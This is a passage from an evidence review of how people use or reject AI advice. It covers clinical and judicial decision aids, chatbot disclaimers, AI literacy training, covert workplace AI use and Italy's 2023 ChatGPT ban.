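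The study also involved no real patients, and the physicians never saw the system's answers. It therefore shows how much good advice might be available but doesn't measure how much doctors would gain from it. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with doctors' in a Boston hospital. The result does not depend on one company's product. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1, a much older model, outperformed physicians on several tasks, including real emergency department cases.

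### Alerts about cardiac arrest

Good advice can help a patient only if it changes what someone does. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

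When the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers analysed 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the program had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't, which was not a significant difference. They were no faster with the alerts either, although the program typically flagged the arrest about 20 seconds before they recognised it.

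On 22 calls, a dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still didn't recognise the cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the program gave no reasons for its alerts. The researchers thought in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training.

But the dispatchers also had some reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts they saw were false. The program caught 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But it also wrongly flagged more of the other calls than they did, so its alerts were accurate only in the sense that they missed few arrests.

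Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests over 16 months. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Since a needless ambulance usually does far less harm than an unrecognised arrest, obeying the alerts looks like the better policy, unless those ambulances would often have been needed elsewhere. Survival was not one of the trial's outcomes, so we can't tell how many deaths recognising those 54 arrests would have prevented.

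This trial was too small to show that the alerts did nothing, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. The researchers had planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in question, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. In a sample of this size, a real improvement of two or three points, about what the trial observed, would usually not have been statistically significant.

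### Radiologists who gain nothing on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing an AI program's predictions about chest X-rays did not make radiologists more accurate on average, although the program was more accurate than most of them. The predictions improved their judgments when the program was confident and worsened them when it was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

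The radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, an error the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the predictions as independent of their reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares these data with its own experiment on AI advice, also reports automation neglect.

On average, these radiologists did about as well without the program as with it, but they could have done better by making better use of its predictions. In a case like this, a hospital director who sees no improvement and switches the program off hasn't harmed patients, but would be wrong to conclude that its predictions are worthless.

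Radiologists in ordinary practice may accept more AI advice over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

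Patient mortality didn't change, so there is no sign that the early rejections caused deaths. But many things besides how one scan is read affect whether a patient dies, and an effect on a small group with missed clots might not show up in the total. How many of the rejected flags were right is also unclear. If most were false, the radiologists were right to reject them at first and may have become too accepting later. The clearest change was that each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month without getting slower.

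### Judges who override risk scores

American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a recommendation from an algorithm, which uses facts such as the defendant's criminal record to predict whether they will miss court or commit another offence. Judges may override the recommendation, but it is difficult to check whether they were right to do so, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

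*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared how often defendants misbehaved under each judge with an estimate of how often they would have misbehaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The study relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random.

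The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and their overrides were both fairer and more accurate. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Forcing every judge to follow the algorithm would lose this minority's improvements, but telling every judge to distrust it would encourage the other 90% to override it more often, which they do badly. General distrust would not help the skilled minority much either, because their advantage came from knowing something specific about the case.

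All this assumes that a good decision is one that prevents misconduct, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024) show in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* why that assumption can fail. After judges in Virginia began to see risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, they gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time the judges seemed to use the scores less.

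One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who get high risk scores because they are more likely than older ones to reoffend. If the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, this leniency was a mistake. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for their crimes. A judge with that view can believe a risk score completely and still set it aside. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle whether the judge is right, because the disagreement is about what sentences are for.

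### Managers who override hiring tests

Employers have a narrower aim, so the harm from an override is easier to measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test.

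Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on useful information the test missed, such as how an applicant behaved in the interview, their employees should have stayed at least as long as other managers' employees. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't prove that every exception was a mistake.

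The researchers had output data for some of the firms and found no sign that managers were giving up length of service to get more productive staff. This matters because a good worker who leaves after six months may be worth more than a poor one who stays for two years. Still, length of service is the employer's measure of success. Applicants may care more about whether the test is fair to them, and a test can predict resignations very well without being fair.

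These algorithms are much simpler than current AI, and neither the courts nor the firms had a policy of distrusting them. The cases are still relevant because managers and judges were completely free to overrule the algorithms when they thought they knew better, and most of them overestimated how often they knew better.

### Accurate chatbots that didn't help

The people in all these cases received the advice, but members of the public who consult a chatbot may never get the good advice it could have given them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command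 R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, and were also no better than that group at choosing what to do.

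Much of the accuracy was lost in the conversation. Users often left out important symptoms, so the model couldn't take them into account. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it might also mention others, and users didn't reliably pick the right one. In Microsoft's simulation, by contrast, the information came from a model that had the whole case file and gave precise answers to precise questions.

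People in this study would have lost nothing by refusing to use a chatbot, because their usual methods worked at least as well. But distrust was not the problem, since telling users to trust the chatbot more would not have supplied the symptoms they left out. These models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. To show that it does, a developer would have to test it with ordinary people, because the old models already scored almost perfectly when tested without them.

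### What the fallback decides

The skin clinic's director can't tell from the mole program's accuracy alone how much switching it off would reduce the doctors' accuracy. If the doctors rate moles no more accurately when they see the program's output, as in the chest X-ray experiment, switching it off wouldn't make their ratings less accurate. The director would still have reason to ask whether the doctors could use the program better.

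If the doctors do find more melanomas with the program, the harm from refusing it depends on who can replace it. A large hospital can have a second dermatologist look at every mole, so the program could be nearly worthless there. A rural clinic may have one overworked general practitioner, and its patients may otherwise wait several months for a specialist, so the same program with the same error rate could save lives. A national instruction to distrust AI would do the most harm in the clinics with the fewest specialists, where doctors also have the least time to notice the cases they miss.

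## Does general suspicion help people spot AI errors?

Suspicion would be worthwhile if it made people better at spotting bad advice, even if they also rejected some good advice. In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people could have gained far more by getting better at telling good advice from bad than by any change in how readily they took advice.

A general warning is the easiest way to make people suspicious, and chatbot users see one constantly: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." To test whether such a warning helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers have to show them both. If all the advice is wrong, someone who has become better at spotting errors will get the same score as someone who now rejects everything.

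### A disclaimer that worked on one task

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment that meets this condition. The researchers recruited 400 people online and gave each person two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools. They also showed each person photographs of two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans, and asked them to judge by eye how many each held. People first answered alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad versions of the advice and chose between them at random.

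One group saw the original advice, and the other three each saw it with one change. The *disclaimer* version ended with a line that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The *highlighting* version coloured the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The *hidden answer* version gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so readers had to work out what it recommended.

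Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They measured how often people followed advice that was better than their own answer (the hit rate) and how often they followed advice that was no better (the false alarm rate). Their *appropriate reliance ratio* is the first rate divided by the second. Taking advice beats refusing it only when this ratio is high enough. However, the ratio can also rise when people become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. In the earlier hypothetical about extra suspicion, it rose from 1.7 to about 2 although discrimination stayed the same. The last column of this table therefore gives $d'$, calculated from the published rates. For the jars, "followed" means moving more than halfway to the advice.

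| | Followed better advice | Followed advice that was no better | Ratio | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| **Jars** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 | 0.57 |
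| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 1.01 | 0.00 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer is evidence in favour of warnings. People who saw it followed less bad advice and, if anything, slightly more good advice, whereas lower trust alone would have made them follow less of both. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. Only with the disclaimer did people who followed advice become less confident when it was bad than when it was good.

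The highlighting and the hidden answer each cut overreliance on the logic questions by more than the disclaimer did. But people who saw those versions also followed good advice less often, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively, although neither drop was statistically significant.

On the jars, the disclaimer seems to have changed only people's bias. They followed less advice, both good and bad, and $d'$ barely changed. Bo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser and a stricter definition of following advice, and the ratio was again slightly higher with the disclaimer, but the difference was never significant. Hiding the answer worked worst on this task. Readers had to finish a calculation to learn the advice, and many apparently didn't bother, so good and bad advice had equal influence.

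The logic result may be partly luck, because it rests on two questions and was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of the ratio. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups either, but with some 200 answers per group, the experiment could easily have missed the expected gain. Only 36% of first answers were right, so much of the overreliance consisted of swapping one wrong answer for another, which did not affect accuracy. A rough calculation from the rates in the table suggests that the disclaimer should have raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

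A bigger doubt is whether the effect would last. Participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a line that appears under every answer, and think the disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Participants had also tried each question before seeing any advice, which many chatbot users do not do.

The reminder to verify may have worked on the logic questions but not the jellybean estimates because people could check the logic answers. A reader who goes back to the passage may find out whether the argument for an answer follows from it, but looking longer at a photograph won't reveal whether a jar holds 700 jellybeans or 850. Such a reminder may help people who can verify the advice and only make everyone else more reluctant to accept it. This is a guess, since the two tasks also differed in other ways, including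 the length of the advice.

### Warnings that changed little

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider warnings about where a particular system tends to fail more promising.

The review cites Bo's experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The experiment doesn't seem to support that claim, because the disclaimer was the only measure in it that clearly improved people's behaviour, though only on one task. The review's own table also lists the experiment as one that examined reliance, not scepticism. Two other studies support the review's conclusion better, although neither measured how well people told correct AI output from errors.

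The first study, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), tested 186 medical students on three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback under ChatGPT's name explained why the other was correct. Half of the students saw ChatGPT's standard warning with this feedback. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

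The researchers had deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diseases, so there was no error for a warier student to catch. The students also relied too little on the advice for a warning to reduce their reliance much. They gave it an average weight of 0.15, half of what is usual in such studies, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with them was already near its minimum. The estimate is also imprecise, as the results are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the odds of a switch. The trial does suggest that warning people who already underuse AI advice does little good.

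The second study is harder to reconcile with the case for general suspicion. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich end up benefiting everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read this article or a harmless one about a radio host. Some readers of the misleading article saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after it. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases, make absurd claims and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about tax and the economy, and their trust in AI-generated information.

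The disclaimer had no significant effect on either rating. The longer passage lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the AI's article on their beliefs. A second experiment gave the same result.

Because all the AI text on economics was misleading, these experiments can't show whether suspicion helped people tell accurate text from misleading text. Suspicion should at least have led people to reject more of what they read, but it didn't. Suspicion alone gave them no idea which sentences were wrong, and correcting the article's specific claims afterwards worked much better. The article's influence disappeared completely only when people got both the correction and the earlier passage, so suspicion may still help prepare people to accept a correction.

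A German court made a similar distinction in 2026. Google argued that users of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, already knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held Google liable for false statements in the summaries, finding that nothing in the content itself had indicated that it was unreliable, according to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden et al., 2026).

### Scepticism that falls on true claims

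Misinformation researchers studied this problem before AI researchers did, and they have tested it on more people. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in survey experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe not only false claims but also true ones.

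Some better-known successes may also have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting fake news. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players spread fake news to learn the tricks behind it. Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable afterwards. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of those studies using signal detection theory. When the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

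Spearing and colleagues do, however, cite several studies in which warning people in advance and explaining the deception, known as *inoculation*, improved their ability to tell factual content from misleading content. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* also reports that explaining AI's failings in advance lowers the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But that figure covers only false items, so it can't show whether people became better at spotting falsehoods or just more distrustful of everything. In some of the work that Spearing and colleagues review, people thought a headline labelled "AI-generated" was less accurate whether it was true or not.

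As with numerical forecasts, indiscriminate doubt does more damage when the source is more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and a warning leads people to reject an extra fifth of each. They will reject 19 more right answers and one more wrong one. If the chatbot had been right only half the time, they would have rejected ten more of each.

The comparison with news has limits. People can believe or disbelieve a headline they scroll past with little consequence, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually needs an answer and has to look elsewhere if they reject the chatbot's. Indiscriminate doubt could therefore be worse with AI than with headlines if people fall back on a poor guess, or better if they turn to a reliable source.

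### Teaching people how AI fails

Training allows more time than a disclaimer to explain what goes wrong and when. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) tested short tutorials for people who were about to make decisions with a model's help. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) report in *Knowing About Knowing* that the tutorials reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but did not change the reliance of weaker performers, who had the most to gain. This may be because knowing that a model can err helps only people with enough skill to recognise the error.

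*Knowing About Knowing* also describes its own tutorial, which addresses a different problem. People who are bad at a task often overestimate their ability (the Dunning–Kruger effect) and so reject advice they need. The tutorial made people's view of their own performance much more realistic, but any improvement in their use of advice was too small to be statistically significant. The tutorial also showed people a mistake by the AI system, which the researchers suggest may have made them less willing to take its advice.

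Showing people AI's mistakes is a popular idea in education. Komissarov (2026) argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that students who have been fooled by a chatbot are better protected than students who have only heard that chatbots invent things, much as a vaccine protects through a weakened form of a disease. In this theory, students move from enthusiasm through disillusionment to calibrated trust. Komissarov has seen students follow this path in class but says nobody has tested the theory for AI.

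In the closest experiment, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), people "debugged" an AI system by critically examining its performance before they used it. They relied on the system less afterwards, but not more appropriately, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. Dietvorst and colleagues had found much the same with forecasting models. People who become disillusioned with a system and learn nothing further are left with a blanket distrust of it, so a course meant to teach calibration needs a way to get them past that stage.

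Longer training doesn't make people immune to AI errors either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave half of them sound suggestions and the other half suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may be because good advice helped rather than because bad advice hurt.

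Practical lessons may work better than general ones. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot for a science task, at least in the short term. Students who can question an explanation from a person or a book may not think to question a chatbot's fluent, confident answer, so the paper recommends teaching the habit of questioning as well as facts about AI. It also recommends judging such lessons by what students do, not just by what they report.

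The pattern across these studies matches the summary in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which notes that literacy training has worked only for people with certain characteristics, and that some other measures reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite evidence that AI literacy tends to lower trust in systems whose workings people can't see. Whether lower trust is an improvement or a loss depends on how good those systems are, so it would be a mistake to judge a course by how sceptical its graduates are.

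### Distrust as a way of thinking

The best psychological argument for suspicion is that it can improve people's reasoning, even about things unrelated to what made them suspicious. Distrust seems to make people consider that things may not be as they appear.

*Distrust and the positive test heuristic* (Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, 2014) used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether they obey it too. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose sets that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Every set gets a yes, so they announce the wrong rule. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order, and people can find it by proposing a set that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, which also gets a yes. People who had just seen an untrustworthy-looking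 face were three times as likely to try such sets as people who had seen a trustworthy-looking one. People who were distrustful by nature also tried them more often, and in both cases those who tried them were more likely to solve the puzzle.

Posten and Mussweiler (2013), in *When distrust frees your mind*, found that people in a distrustful state relied less on stereotypes when judging others. They attribute this to a tendency to look for differences instead of similarities.

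If these effects carry over, a suspicious reader would look for cases where a chatbot's answer fails, and would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But suspicion helps in the Wason puzzle because people can test their doubts. They get an immediate, truthful reply to each set they propose. It helps them to doubt their own first guess, but if they also doubted the replies, they would never solve the puzzle.

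Applied to AI, this supports asking what would show that an answer is wrong and then checking, which helps only when checking is possible. It does not support discounting all AI answers equally, because that involves no testing. Posten and Mussweiler's result is even stronger evidence against a blanket policy, since judging each AI system by its category is a kind of stereotyping. The laboratory effects come from brief encounters with a face or a cue, and a standing office policy of distrusting AI might not keep people as alert after the first week.

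### What people never learn about advice they ignore

Suspicion also affects which mistakes people can discover. People who avoid something after a bad experience stop collecting evidence about it, so they may never correct a first impression that was due to bad luck. Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one.

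Suppose a mechanic has a program that recommends opening certain pumps to look for worn parts. The mechanic can find out whether the program was right only by opening the pump, because a pump left shut can fail later for many reasons. Say the program is right 60% of the time about pumps that the mechanic would have left shut. The mechanic follows its advice three times and gives up on the program if it is wrong at least twice.

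Out of 100 mechanics who do this, about 35 will give up on the program through bad luck alone. They will then open no more pumps on its advice, so they will never find out that it was usually right. If the program is instead right only 40% of the time, about 35 mechanics will keep it because it happens to start well. But they will go on opening pumps, and after a few dozen they will notice that most of the pumps are fine and realize their trust was mistaken.

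Experience can therefore make people more suspicious than the evidence justifies. In *Why so cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one with money in an economic game. People greatly underestimated how many of the strangers would treat them fairly. Some participants then learned the outcome only for strangers they had trusted, as happens in life, and remained as cynical as people who received no feedback. Others learned what every stranger had done and became less cynical.

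The same remedy is available for AI advice. If the workshop opened all its pumps at the annual overhaul and compared what it found with the program's ignored recommendations, a mechanic who had given up on the program would see that it had been right about 30 times out of 50. This would fill the gap in the evidence, but the mechanic might still refuse to use the program. Dietvorst's participants saw a model's full results beside their own, and many still bet on themselves.

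One-sided feedback can sustain mistaken trust as well as mistaken distrust, depending on which decision produces a result. If the program advises leaving a pump shut, a mechanic who follows the advice doesn't find out whether it was right, and mistaken trust can last for years. At the skin clinic, a doctor who accepts a "harmless" rating sends no tissue to the laboratory and may never hear about a melanoma the program missed.

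Over a longer period, distrust might even weaken people's ability to judge. *Trust, gullibility, and social intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) reports that people with high general trust in others paid more attention to signs that somebody was untrustworthy, and predicted more accurately who would cooperate in an experiment. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's explanation is that trusting people deal with more people and so get more practice at telling who is honest, while distrustful people avoid the risk but don't develop the skill. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are bad at spotting cheats sensibly learning to avoid strangers. If Yamagishi is right, and if judging AI answers is a similar skill, people who refuse to use AI will be poorly prepared when they have to use it.

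Refusing advice also has a less obvious drawback for people's own knowledge of the subject. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) focuses on people's first guess at each question, made before they receive any advice on it. In its third experiment, 160 students estimated distances between European capitals, first for ten pairs without advice and then for 20 more with it. The advice came from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants, and half of the students knew how their advisor had ranked.

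Students with the good advisor became better at the task. The average error of their first guesses fell from 56% of the true distance to 37% among those who knew nothing about the advisor's rank, and from 68% to 32% among those who knew it. The second gain was not significantly larger. The students had apparently learned something about scale, such as that their guesses were generally too high. About three-quarters of the total benefit of the advice came from this learning, and only a quarter came from adjusting each answer towards the advice. Bad advice did not significantly harm first guesses.

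Weight on advice does not measure this benefit. A person who reads good advice but always keeps their own answer scores 0, even though reading it may improve their next answer. Refusing advice and uniformly discounting it therefore differ more than their effects on a single decision suggest, because only refusal prevents people from seeing the advice.

Schultze and colleagues used human advisors and a task in which one good benchmark corrects many guesses at once, so the gains may be much smaller where each case is different. In colonoscopy, by contrast, there is evidence that working with AI can weaken unaided skill. The students in the Schultze study committed to an answer before they saw any advice and could compare the two, whereas a doctor who watches for marks on a screen has no first answer to compare.

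## Do bans and stigma drive AI use out of sight?

A ban on AI prevents AI errors only as far as people obey it. Critics of bans argue that many people don't, and keep using AI in secret, with worse tools and nobody checking the results. If so, distrust could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

The argument combines three claims: people hide their use of AI, distrust makes them hide it, and hidden use is more dangerous than open use. There is good evidence that a sizeable minority of workers hide their use. Experiments also show that colleagues think less of people who admit to using AI, which gives workers a motive to hide it, though other motives matter too. The evidence that hiding AI use makes it more dangerous is mostly indirect.

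*Covert use* means using AI while hiding it from an employer, client, teacher or regulator. Businesses more often talk about "shadow AI", meaning AI use outside an organisation's approved systems. Either can happen without the other. An employee might tell their manager about using an unapproved chatbot, or pass off an approved tool's draft as their own work. Most surveys cover unapproved tools, so they measure covert use only roughly.

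### How many people hide it

The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026 (Telecompaper, *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*, 2026). Almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026).

Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports that 63% of workers in the same survey had used generative AI for work and that 31%, in answer to a different question, were using it without their employer's knowledge. TechRadar's *Nearly a third of AI users are hiding it from their employers* makes clear that the 31% is a share of AI users, so it comes to about 20% of all workers, twice the share who had used a banned or disapproved tool. Many of these people presumably have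 employers who wouldn't mind.

Other surveys report much more rule-breaking. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries and, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, more than 32,000 employees. TechInformed reports that nearly half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that breached company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. In Deloitte's *Trust ID Workforce AI Report* (2025), 43% of workers with access to generative AI at work said they had used unapproved tools.

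The highest figures come from companies that sell workplace software. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 office staff at large firms in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States. Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions* reports that 71% of the 2,003 British employees in a survey Microsoft commissioned in October 2025 had used unapproved AI tools.

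| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, UK, 2026 | All workers | Using a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Deloitte, UK, 2026 | AI users | Using generative AI without their employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Workers with generative AI available at work | Using unapproved tools | 43% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Employees in 47 countries | Using AI in ways that breached company policy | Nearly half |
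| PagerDuty, 2026 | Office staff outside IT, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, who had used AI for work | Using AI tools they believed were not allowed | 66% |
| Microsoft, UK, 2025 | Employees | Using unapproved consumer AI tools | 71% |

Much of the spread in these percentages comes from who was surveyed. The percentage is higher when a survey leaves out people who never use AI, or when it covers only office staff at large companies, which are more likely to have a policy that staff can break.

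Wording matters at least as much. A tool can be "unapproved" because nobody has considered it. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, 60% of workers said their employer had no AI guidelines or they weren't sure whether it did. If a company has approved no AI tools, everyone who uses AI there is using an unapproved one. "Breaching company policy" is broader in another way, because it includes pasting a client's file into a tool that the company allows for other purposes.

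Even so, the Microsoft figure is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's. If only 63% of British workers had ever used generative AI for work by mid-2026, 71% can't have used unapproved AI tools for work the previous October. Either many of the 71% were using the tools at work for private purposes, or the two surveys reached very different people. Microsoft benefits from a high figure because it sells an approved alternative to the consumer tools. That doesn't make the figure false, but Deloitte's survey is a better guide because it was more than ten times larger and its questions were more specific.

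Unapproved use isn't always hidden. Of the people in the PagerDuty survey who had broken the rules, 53% said they had received informal feedback as a result, and 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. If those answers are accurate, their employers knew about much of this use.

But surveys may also underestimate covert use, because people who hide their AI use from an employer may hide it from a survey too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas which found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where they had little to lose. Deloitte's 10% and 20% may therefore be too low, but they still indicate that covert use is common and that most people who use AI at work don't conceal it.

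### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

A sudden nationwide ban gives better evidence of what bans do than surveys, which can't separate a ban's effect from the many other differences between companies that ban AI and companies that allow it. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and lifted it about four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect on software developers using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every change, so they could compare Italian developers' work just before and just after the ban. They then subtracted the change among developers in neighbouring countries over the same days. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the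 approach of Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the ban. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after it and then recovered. They suggested that developers had lost time looking for ways round the block.

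However, the 50% referred only to *releases*, which are finished versions of a program that a developer makes available for others to install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. This was the only significant effect among the eight comparisons the researchers made for those two days. Broader measures, such as the total number of actions on GitHub, did not change significantly, and nothing changed significantly for developers who listed no organisation.

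*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces their first paper and reaches a different conclusion. Across all developers, the ban had no significant effect on how much they produced. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 developers instead of about 8,000, added Spain to the comparison countries, compared four working days before the ban with four after it, and used broader measures of output.

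The overall result combined different effects on developers with newer and older accounts. Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day after the ban, compared with an average of 23%. A measure of how often project owners accepted their suggested changes rose by nearly half. Among developers with older accounts, whom the researchers treat as more experienced, the share who closed an *issue* (a reported bug or other outstanding task) on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 2.0%.

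Some of these results are stronger than others. Researchers who test many outcomes will find some apparent effects by luck, and Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this. After the correction, the newer developers' higher acceptance rate was still clearly significant, but their rise in output was only marginally so, and the experienced developers' drop in output was no longer significant. When they compared people working on the same projects, they did find further signs that experienced developers produced less. The age of an account is also a crude measure of experience, since a programmer with twenty years in the job may have joined GitHub in 2018.

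Anyone who cites the 50% fall as the effect of banning AI is therefore citing a result that the same researchers have superseded. The revision also weakens their original explanation, because newer developers probably wouldn't have produced more if they had spent those days trying to reach ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving these developers code with faults they couldn't recognise, though it may just have distracted them. This is some support for refusing AI when people can't check its answers. It is little evidence of what a ban would do to developers now, because coding models have improved enormously since 2023.

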